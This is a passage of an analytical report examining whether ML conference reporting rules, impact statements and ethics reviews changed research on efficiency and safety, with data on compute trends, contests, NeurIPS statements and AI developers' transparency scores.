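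None of these counts shows what share of ordinary papers aims at efficiency. The 2019 sample, which sorted papers by aim, would be a natural baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated it. The closest substitute is in *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023), which covers results that researchers had posted for 20 public benchmarks by October 2023, four years into the campaign. Over 80% of the papers reported measures of accuracy rather than efficiency, and ten of the benchmarks had no efficiency results.

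Repeating the 2019 sample would not settle the question, because about 20 papers per conference is too few to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. That would take roughly 200 papers from each period, so someone would have to classify more old papers as well as new ones. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) raises another objection, that a paper's main contribution is too crude a measure. An author can aim for accuracy and still choose a more efficient way to reach it. The paper's own keyword count in computational linguistics papers shows mentions of training time, energy and emissions rising but still low.

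### The same performance for less money

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Their data cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but less than five-fold a year two years later.

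Prices can fall without any technical progress, since a company may cut its profit margin or sell at a loss to win customers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They reasoned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sell for close to what they cost to operate. If prices fall faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects competition. They then divided out the falling price of hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Here are the yearly factors for two benchmarks:

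| | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The lower three factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. The algorithms factor is about threefold a year on both benchmarks, though the margin of error for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. This factor includes everything the other factors don't cover, such as better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the threefold rate is close to the rate for training efficiency, which makes it more believable.

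Researchers were therefore finding ways to do the same work with much less computation, as the campaign wanted, but they had already been doing so for years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. That is a more than 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year, before any conference asked authors about GPUs. The newer threefold rate is for running language models rather than training image classifiers, so it doesn't show that progress sped up after 2019.

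The companies behind many of these gains also reveal less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training time or parameter counts for several of the most resource-intensive models. Conference checklists don't apply to products that companies launch without submitting a paper. OpenAI cut the price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond more than 700-fold while these companies were becoming more secretive. If disclosure were an important cause of efficiency, their progress should have slowed.

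### Total compute and the rebound effect

Leading AI developers show no sign of restraint in their use of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance every year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives roughly 5, so companies seem to have used all the gains from better chips for larger training runs while also spending much more money on them. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

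Emissions have risen too. Stanford HAI puts the emissions from training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at 72,816 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That is about 256 times Strubell's figure for the architecture search, which turned out to be far too high. The Grok estimate also comes from outsiders and could be badly wrong, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to reverse the comparison.

Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, found that training energy use grew exponentially over the decade to 2023 across about 200 notable models for which they could estimate GPU-hours. They also simulated electricity becoming 25% cleaner every year from 2019, so that by 2024 a kilowatt-hour would have caused less than a quarter of the 2019 emissions. Even then, the carbon footprint of training rose.

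Morand and colleagues found one hint of the change the campaign wanted. Among the models that needed the least energy, consumption rose until 2019 and then fell back to its 2012 level by 2023. They suggest that Green AI research may have contributed, but caution that the group is too small for reliable conclusions. Some of these models may also be adaptations of larger ones, whose builders had already used most of the energy. All of this evidence concerns notable models. Nobody has comparable figures for the GPU-hours of ordinary conference papers, so some academics may have cut back without anyone noticing.

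Efficiency and total use can rise together because of the rebound effect, in which people respond to a cheaper resource by using more of it. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments at 10 GPU-hours each, for a total of 1,000 GPU-hours, and then finds a method that halves the cost of each one:

| Experiments after the improvement | GPU-hours used | Change from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | −500 |
| 140 | 700 | −300 |
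| 250 | 1,250 | +250 |

In the second case, the lab gives up 40% of the possible saving. In the third, it uses more than before, which economists call the Jevons paradox. CatalystNeuro's company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* predicts this outcome for language models as their price falls.

Gundlach and colleagues describe how the best available result can become more expensive even as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next small gain in accuracy takes 100 times as much computing, the new best result costs ten times more than the old one. They found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024), which surveyed image models, also found that researchers over time produced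 both more accurate models that used more energy and less accurate ones that used less. Energy use across the full range of models varied by a factor of about 10,000.

Total compute use could have risen without efficiency gains, because AI also became more useful and companies would have wanted more compute even at constant prices. But the rise contradicts the forecast in the title of the 2022 paper by Patterson's team, that the footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Patterson's team was reassured by machine learning's steady share of Google's energy use. Morand and colleagues reply that a steady share of a fast-growing total also grows fast.

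Reporting rules are also weak against the rebound effect. A "price tag" for each result rewards a team for using less compute per run, but the team can use the savings for more runs. Even if every paper reported its total compute honestly, an author could still write more papers. Campaigners concerned about emissions would need a limit on the total across papers, and no conference has one.

### Other reasons to save compute

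Researchers had strong motives for efficiency unrelated to conference forms. One of the oldest was to run models on phones, which have little memory and small batteries. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) cites SqueezeNet from 2016, which matched AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters, and MobileNets from 2017, a family of networks for mobile devices. Both are the kind of research that Green AI called for in 2019.

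The cost of serving users became more important once chatbots had millions of them. A company trains a model once but pays for computation every time someone asks it a question, so a small saving per answer adds up. Competition makes that saving more valuable. As of March 2026, four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on human votes, and Stanford HAI says this is shifting competition toward cost and reliability. The conference forms cover the compute behind an experiment but not the cost of serving a model. If the forms were driving efficiency research, it would probably have grown mainly in cheaper training and experimentation. Research on making models cheaper to run has also grown rapidly, which is better explained by commercial pressure.

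Of the possible causes of a change in research topics, chip scarcity has the most convincing evidence. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that research in China then shifted its relative emphasis toward compressing models, running them with less compute, adapting them by changing few parameters, and using them on small devices. Researchers in China and elsewhere submit to the same conferences and fill in the same reporting forms, so the forms can't explain a shift specific to China.

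The study can't isolate the effect of the export controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them and the Chinese government was already promoting open models that people could run locally. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association rather than a proven effect. Even so, nobody has produced a comparison this good for a reporting rule. The study also suggests that researchers change topics when a shortage affects what they can build, even if nobody asks them to report anything.

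### How much credit reporting deserves

The campaign for energy reporting probably helped produce a small body of research on AI's footprint and the tools that measure it. The campaign's papers gave that research a name, and many later authors cite them. But this is an effect of persuasive papers, which researchers could have read even if no conference had changed its submission form.

Reporting norms deserve even less credit. They have made descriptions of hardware more common, but no study has shown that asking about compute increased the share of papers aimed at efficiency or reduced anyone's total compute. Acceptance doesn't seem to reward using less compute either, given the link between GPUs and acceptance at CVPR in 2026. Any effect on total compute is too small to see against fivefold yearly growth. Nobody has measured research aims well enough to rule out a modest effect on them.

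The best counterexample is a voluntary disclosure. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours, worth roughly $5.6 million at rental prices. The figure drew worldwide attention because it was so low, and it made cheap training a point of competition. But DeepSeek had an obvious reason to publish a number that made it look good. The total also left out earlier research and failed attempts, the same kind of omission that Strubell's team had complained about in 2019. A published number can clearly affect competition when it is surprising and customers care about it, but few of the GPU-hour figures that researchers enter on conference forms meet either condition.

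### Contests that rank speed or cost

DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers ran from 2017 to 2020, ranked entrants by how long they took to train a model to a fixed accuracy and, separately, by how much the training cost. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the model had to include the right label among its top five guesses for 93% of the images.

| ImageNet record | October 2017 | March 2020 |
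|---|---|---|
| Shortest training time | About 10 days | 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| Lowest training cost | About $1,113 | $7.43 |

The cost fell 150-fold in under two and a half years. At the background rates given above, 1.7-fold a year for algorithms and 1.4-fold for hardware, it would have fallen about ninefold. Some of the extra drop was not real progress, because the organizers supplied the first entries and had not tuned them for speed. Entrants could also combine many existing tricks. Still, the contest attracted serious work from Google, Intel, Alibaba and fast.ai, a small group that teaches free courses. In 2018, fast.ai reached the target in 18 minutes for about $40 of rented computing.

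Entrants did tune their methods to the contest. The fast.ai team trained on small images first and switched to larger ones later, a real saving that others could use. It also changed the shape of the test images so that less of each photograph was cut off. That raised the measured accuracy and let the model reach the 93% threshold sooner, without making the training itself any faster. Coleman, Kang and colleagues, who helped run the contest, found in *Analysis of DAWNBench* (2019) that the speed-tuned models did nearly as well on new images as conventionally trained ones. But entries that spread training over many machines could spend more than half their time on communication between the machines. A ranking by time rewards adding chips even if they are partly idle, so it can favor an entry that wastes energy.

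DAWNBench's second task was to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and hobbyists and researchers kept racing to that target after the contest closed. One of them, Keller Jordan, used this race and a similar one for a small language model to develop Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Chinese lab Moonshot found that Muon needed about half the compute of the standard method and used a version of it to train its Kimi K2 model in 2025. No one has traced a path nearly this direct from a reporting form to a change in practice.

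DAWNBench was succeeded by MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by an industry consortium. In MLPerf's main division, all entrants must use the same model, so they compete on chips and software. The results are useful to hardware buyers, and chip makers put a lot of work into them, but this division gives researchers little reason to invent a more efficient model. A separate division allows changes to the model. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a related energy benchmark, MLPerf Power.

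At least one contest came directly out of the Green AI campaign. At NeurIPS in 2020, entrants wrote programs to translate English instructions into computer commands, and the organizers measured each program's energy use with the tool Henderson's team had built. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) describes an efficiency track that rewarded the lowest energy use among the five most accurate entries, so a tiny program that got everything wrong couldn't win. A similar accuracy requirement could keep a safety ranking from favoring useless models.

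Alonso-Robisco and colleagues had ChatGPT write a text-analysis program under several sets of instructions. General encouragement to save energy made no reliable difference, while specific limits on what to compute cut running time and emissions and left the useful results practically the same. The analogy to researchers is loose, since they have careers to protect and a chatbot does not, but it suggests that limits may work better than encouragement, and a checklist question is closer to encouragement.

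Several current leaderboards show cost next to performance. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on visual puzzles, began to emphasize cost after OpenAI set a record in December 2024 at about $3,000 per puzzle, by Gundlach's figure. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for less than $12 per puzzle. The leaderboard may have encouraged this drop in cost, but the comparison overstates its effect. The 2024 system had tried each puzzle about a thousand times, which left an unusual amount of waste to remove, and AI prices were falling generally.

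The effect on entrants is easier to see in a contest that ARC Prize also runs, which has a fixed computing budget. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, used a small model to solve 24% of a harder set of puzzles at about 20 cents per puzzle. That figure leaves out the larger models they had first used to generate practice puzzles. Like a team that reports only its final training run, they moved computation to a stage that the rules didn't count.

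The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from a group led by Princeton researchers, plots accuracy against cost for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Its more than 21,000 test runs cost about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. A buyer could save money with that information, but nobody has shown that developers now build cheaper agents because of it.

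Unlike conference forms, these leaderboards don't rely on self-reported figures, because the people who run the test pay for the computation and know what it cost. Gundlach and colleagues want all evaluators to publish these costs. However, this method covers only the cost of using a model, not the compute used to train it.

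## Did impact statements and safety questions change what researchers worked on?

No published study links impact statements, or any other conference question about harm, to what researchers chose to work on next. The existing studies look at what authors wrote. In 2020, when NeurIPS made a statement compulsory, nine in ten accepted papers discussed consequences at least briefly. A year later the statement was optional, and only about a third did. Safety research has grown, but it was already growing before the rule, and other factors explain the growth better.

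### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

In early 2020, NeurIPS announced that every submission needed a section on the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible good and bad effects on society. The section didn't count toward the eight-page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had reviewers assess the impact statement separately from the paper's merits. Reviewers scored the paper's contributions from 1 to 10, then answered "yes", "no" or "only partially" when asked whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact. They could also flag an ethical concern, but NeurIPS told them that their rating "should be independent of this". NeurIPS had promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement.

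The ethics review had more force but covered very few papers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes the program chairs' account. NeurIPS recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Of the 13 papers that qualified, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. The blogger complained that outsiders couldn't tell which criteria led to the four rejections. Other researchers therefore couldn't learn from those decisions which projects to avoid.

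### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They treated anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They counted 185 papers, or 10%, as having opted out, though 74 of the short statements were hard to classify. Only a quarter of theory papers opted out, even though NeurIPS had told theorists they didn't have to write a statement. Among papers on applications, 2% opted out.

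The impact statements were short, averaging 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half were 138 words or shorter. Authors also tended to focus more on benefits than harms. Ashurst's team found synonyms of "positive" in 90% of statements, synonyms of "negative" in 80%, and synonyms of "limitation" in 37%. Counting synonyms is crude, because an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using these words. But a team led by Priyanka Nanayakkara saw the same tendency when it read a sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative consequences, and others said there were none.

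Although the question about consequences was open-ended, most answers discussed problems the field had already named. The most common themes in Nanayakkara's sample were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment and interpretability (10% each), and all of these already had a research literature in 2020. Ashurst's team counted the word "safety" 202 times across all the statements, so at most 202 papers (11%) used it. This count understates interest in safety, because concerns about robustness were often concerns about a kind of safety.

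The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and this analysis was some authors' main contribution to the paper. OpenAI then built much more capable language models. Writing the statement may have helped its researchers make those models safer, but it didn't move the company to a different line of research.

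In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 84% of those who had submitted a paper wrote the impact statement with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statement, yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs was adequate. Most of those who spent less than an hour on the statement had their papers accepted. One respondent expected the statements "to become pro forma with time", since authors could look at earlier papers for inspiration. The survey covered how authors wrote their statements and what they thought of the rule, but not whether the rule affected their research plans.

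### Which predictions came true

While the requirement was still new, Prunkl and colleagues described four ways it might help. Researchers might foresee consequences sooner, act on them, become more reflective, or help the community see where it agreed and disagreed about risks. Acting on consequences matters most for redirecting research. Prunkl's team hoped that some researchers would "change the direction of their research" to reduce harm, and that a generation trained to think about impacts would choose its research agendas accordingly.

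Ashurst and colleagues checked these predictions against the statements. They found signs of reflection, since most authors attempted a statement, but reported no evidence of action. They also found signs of coordination, since the statements showed which issues authors widely recognized.

Impact statements could hardly have provided evidence that researchers changed what they worked on. A researcher who drops a project because of its possible harms never submits the paper, so there is no statement to analyze. Prunkl's team also pointed out that authors write the statement after finishing the research, whereas funders and the boards that review research on human subjects ask their questions before it starts. A conference can therefore influence only the next project, which an analysis of this year's statements won't detect.

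Ashurst and colleagues found evidence for two of the six failures that Prunkl's team feared: poor-quality statements and the trivialization of ethics. They inferred trivialization from the many very short statements, which is weak evidence because a short statement can be appropriate for a paper on convergence rates. Other feared effects, such as resentment and polarization, wouldn't necessarily show up in the statements. Ashurst's team also cautioned that the rule was in its first year and that NeurIPS had given authors little guidance.

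### What happened when the section became optional

NeurIPS dropped its compulsory impact section after one year. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the section with a checklist question on whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, and let them put any discussion wherever it fitted best. The chairs hoped this would make the subject part of writing the paper rather than an afterthought.

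The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to devote the extra page to societal impacts, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found that 768 papers, or 32.9%, discussed societal impact.

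| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on societal impact | Separate section, compulsory | Checklist question, discussion optional |
| Does the discussion count toward the page limit? | No | Yes |
| Accepted papers with a discussion | 90% | 33% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words (main text only) |
| Papers sent to ethics review | 13 | 265 |
| Conditional acceptances on ethical grounds | 7 | 8 |
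| Rejections on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

The search may have missed some discussions. Liu's team read 12 of the 1,566 papers the search hadn't flagged and found no discussion in any of them, but with so few checked, the search could still have missed discussions in about a fifth of the 1,566. That would raise the share to 48%, still about half the 2020 figure.

The conference's decision to stop requiring impact statements is the nearest thing to an experiment on them. The conference and presumably many of the authors were the same, and the main change was that authors no longer had to write the section. If a year of compulsory statements had created a habit, more papers would probably have kept a discussion of impacts. But one year is a short time to form a habit, and the new page limit gave authors another reason to cut the discussion.

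Few authors who discussed impact in 2021 described doing anything about the harms. Liu's team read a random sample of 231 discussions. In 14%, authors wrote about malicious users, often suggesting that they could not control such misuse. One paper noted that its method could serve "a variety of purposes beyond our control." Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 of the 231 papers and had put one into practice in only five. If the sample is representative, about 17 of the 2,334 accepted papers, fewer than one in a hundred, combined a discussion of impact with a working countermeasure. Those five papers are the best evidence in the statements that concern about harm shaped the research, but nobody knows whether their authors would have done the same without being asked.

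### Ethics review and the threat of rejection

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021 and recruited 105 ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the conference normally assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, however likely the paper was to be accepted.

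The ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors add a discussion of the problem. In other cases they recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could access the code. NeurIPS made acceptance conditional on such changes for eight papers, and all eight were eventually accepted. It rejected one paper because the authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

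These eight papers are better evidence that a conference changed research than anything in the impact statements. The organizers named a specific problem, an expert had looked at it, and the authors would have lost their publication if they had ignored it. But the changes came at the end of projects the authors had already chosen, and they affected only about one submission in a thousand.

The review was also too unpredictable to steer authors away from hazardous topics. As part of a wider test of consistency, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other. In about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer saw an ethical issue.

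Reviewers at NeurIPS flagged some papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented, so the lower acceptance rate of flagged papers (16%, compared with 25.6% for all submissions) is not clear evidence of a penalty for risky topics. Other papers escaped notice until the chairs searched the submissions for retracted datasets and for work on generating faces or voices. Authors could therefore learn little from the flags about whether a topic would cause trouble.

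NeurIPS kept the process going. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 experts to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed.

### The questions authors answer now

NeurIPS still asks authors about harm, but in milder terms than in 2020. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) said that submissions were "expected to include a discussion" of potential negative impacts. Its answers to authors' questions (2025) said that authors "should still consider" such impacts but need not include a section on them.

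In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS asks whether authors discussed negative impacts "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper. According to the guidelines, researchers who improve the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes, but those who develop a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks don't need to mention that people could use it to train deepfake models faster.

That is a sensible way to avoid thousands of identical paragraphs, but like the rule Vishwarupe's team proposed, it leaves out many papers that make AI more capable. A faster training method, for example, can advance every kind of AI model, including dangerous ones.

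Authors also state on the checklist whether they have safeguards for the responsible release of models "with a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a good-faith effort. Authors can address this question by restricting or withholding the release of a model they have already built. The question might well make releases more careful, but it gives authors little reason to build something else.

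Nobody seems to have published a count of how many authors answer "not applicable" to the safeguards question. Counting would be fairly easy because the completed checklists are public, but the result would need careful interpretation. Under the guidelines, "NA" can mean either that the question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. Many papers also release no model that anyone could misuse. It would be more informative to count how many authors who release a language model or an image generator say the question doesn't apply to them.

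The closest available figure comes from the EMNLP checklists, where more than half of authors dismissed the question on risks. Jinnath and Zhao add that, as far as they know, these authors were aware their answers would be public. If so, that awareness was not enough to make them write more.

ICML requires an impact statement but lets authors use its ready-made sentence. In its 2024 paper guidelines, ICML asks whether authors discussed potential negative impacts. It suggests that they look for a direct path to harmful applications and consider people who might lose out even if others benefit. Authors who use the ready-made sentence can meet the impact statement requirement without doing any of this.

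There seems to be no published count of how many ICML papers use the sentence either, although a simple text search could produce one. The share is probably well above the 10% that opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, because opting out required researchers to declare that the question didn't apply to their work, whereas copying ICML's sentence looks more like compliance.

### Did more researchers turn to safety?

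In a 2020 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to …*, one commenter expected many poor impact statements but thought the requirement might gradually make concern about safety normal, so that "safety work will become more accepted as valuable." Another replied, "Goodhart's Law poised to strike", referring to the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

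Testing the first prediction requires the share of safety papers at NeurIPS before and after 2020, with safety defined the same way throughout. The 2020 data give only a rough starting point. Authors chose a primary subject area when they submitted, and 77 of the 1,898 accepted papers (4%) were under "social aspects of machine learning". That category could leave out safety research, such as a paper on making image classifiers harder to fool that was submitted under "deep learning", and could include papers that don't deal with accidents or misuse, such as a study of fairness in lending.

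The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. It also found that the annual output of safety research had grown by 315% over that period, or about 33% a year. But machine learning as a whole was also growing fast. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the growth in NeurIPS submissions at roughly 40% a year over the five years to 2020. The rise in safety papers is therefore not enough to show that researchers were turning away from other topics.

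The period covered also makes it hard to credit the impact statement. Three of the six years came before the rule, and the last ended only about two years after researchers wrote the first statements. Projects take time, so any effect on topics would mostly have come later. The observatory's count also includes work from many conferences and journals that never required such a statement.

Ashurst's team published a dataset that lists the authors, subject area and full impact statement of each accepted paper. Someone could use it to follow the authors for five years and see whether those who wrote long, critical statements moved toward safety more often than those who wrote "not applicable". The first group was probably already more interested in safety, so a difference wouldn't prove that writing the statements had changed anyone's research. But finding no difference would make it hard to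 argue that the statements had mattered much.

### Models, money and jobs

More capable models probably did the most to draw researchers into safety. In 2020, a researcher could write about the misuse of language models, but few people had used one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, millions of people were talking to a model that was supposed to refuse certain requests, and many tried to get around the refusals. That gave researchers a new problem and a product they could test themselves. It also made safety papers easier to justify to reviewers, because the harm was no longer hypothetical.

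Funding gave researchers another reason to work on safety. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on the safety of AI systems more capable than humans. A grant can pay a doctoral student for several years and, unlike an impact statement, comes before the research begins.

AI companies also hire safety researchers, and they influence many researchers they don't employ. In Ashurst's data, 39% of the papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author affiliated with a company, and 13% had one from Google. When such companies start a safety team, their academic collaborators may take up safety work too, and students notice which skills lead to jobs. Companies can just as easily draw researchers away from safety, since they also hire people to make models more capable.

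Nobody has separated these three causes, and they reinforce one another. Better models make safety more urgent, which attracts money, which creates jobs. But each can explain why safety research would grow at many conferences at once and keep growing after NeurIPS relaxed its rule. NeurIPS required impact statements for only one year, and two thirds of accepted papers had no such discussion the year after. The requirement may still have made a few reviewers more receptive to safety papers, or given a few students a first reason to think about harm. Nobody surveyed reviewers' attitudes before and after, so such a small effect would have gone unnoticed.

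## Safety results on leaderboards and in developers' reports

AI companies publish much of their most influential work outside conferences. When they can choose what to disclose, they report a lot about what their models can do and far less about safety, at least in a form that outsiders can compare. Leaderboards can supply some of the missing results by testing the models directly. On one leaderboard, the lowest rate of made-up answers has fallen sharply within a year, but no developer is known to have changed its training because of a safety ranking.

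### How far a conference rule can reach

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in a NeurIPS paper, so the conference's 2020 rule on impact statements applied to it. Today a company usually launches a model with a blog post and a model card or system card, a document on its own website that describes the model and how the company tested it. Program chairs cannot desk-reject these documents, and companies now build nearly all notable models, so a conference rule could miss most of the models that a safety requirement is meant for.

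Company researchers often submit papers to conferences, so a conference rule could affect how companies describe a new training method, for example. But a company that dislikes the rule can post the paper online instead, or keep the method secret. Vishwarupe's team expects companies to accept stricter rules for the prestige of peer review. Individual researchers who may want another job someday seem more likely to do so than companies with a product to launch.

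A conference could try to extend its influence by accepting only papers about models whose developers have published safety results. This would mostly hurt outside researchers, such as a doctoral student who tests a popular model but can't make its developer publish anything. It would also keep out independent tests of the most secretive companies' models.

Developers haven't always published reports on time, even after making promises to governments. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which critics called a breach of its commitments to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists dated cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, but the company still decides what goes into them. Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency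 concerns*, criticizes the company for not saying how often that model makes things up.

### How open companies are

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data or the results of risk tests. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices. They scored 13 companies and had to gather the information themselves for six of them.

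| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes to the index exaggerate the drop in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the indicators were revised and several became harder to satisfy. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the drop. Still, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published the compute, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

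The rise in 2024 is better evidence that asking companies for information can get them to disclose it. For that edition, the researchers required companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which would explain most of the 21-point rise. The direct request and the public ranking together evidently got them to publish more, although several later disclosed less. But companies could gain these points by writing down what they already knew. In some of the new disclosures, for example, they stated that they hadn't used human labor to create training data.

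Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

Companies satisfied only 32% of the indicators on risk, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied 60%, Google 20% and xAI none. There are five of these indicators, so each one a company satisfies adds 20 percentage points to its score.

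### Which test results companies publish

Stanford HAI also checked which benchmark results developers reported for seven leading models from 2025, each from a different company. It chose nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of what it calls responsible AI, including tests for bias, hacking ability and resistance to harmful requests. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 on responsible AI. Anthropic reported three of those five, for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI and Mistral reported one each. Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI reported none.

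These counts show that a buyer, or a researcher looking for a score to beat, can compare these models on mathematics and coding but hardly at all on safety. They don't measure how much safety testing companies do. As Stanford HAI points out, companies also run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely report the results on benchmarks that their competitors also use. A company could publish a long and careful system card without adding to these counts.

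*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

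Part of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside work that evaluated one of the seven topics, and it kept only peer-reviewed papers. An outsider who had nothing to say about bias would not have turned up in the search for bias, whereas a developer's report that ignored the subject scored zero. The change in developers' reports over time is more informative. Reuel's quarterly figures work out to these averages:

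| Topic | Models released in 2022 (17) | Models released in January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Hate speech and other sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.81 |

New companies with sparser reports may explain some of the decline, but Reuel's team also found that Meta, Google and Anthropic gave less detail over successive releases. Environmental reporting fell during the campaign for carbon disclosure, even as conference authors became slightly more likely to report emissions. The study left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so its figures provide little evidence about catastrophic risks.

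The team also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One explained the missing environmental figures by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". When reporting is voluntary, a company can avoid embarrassment much more easily by leaving the number out than by using less energy. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they are consistent with the decline in reporting.

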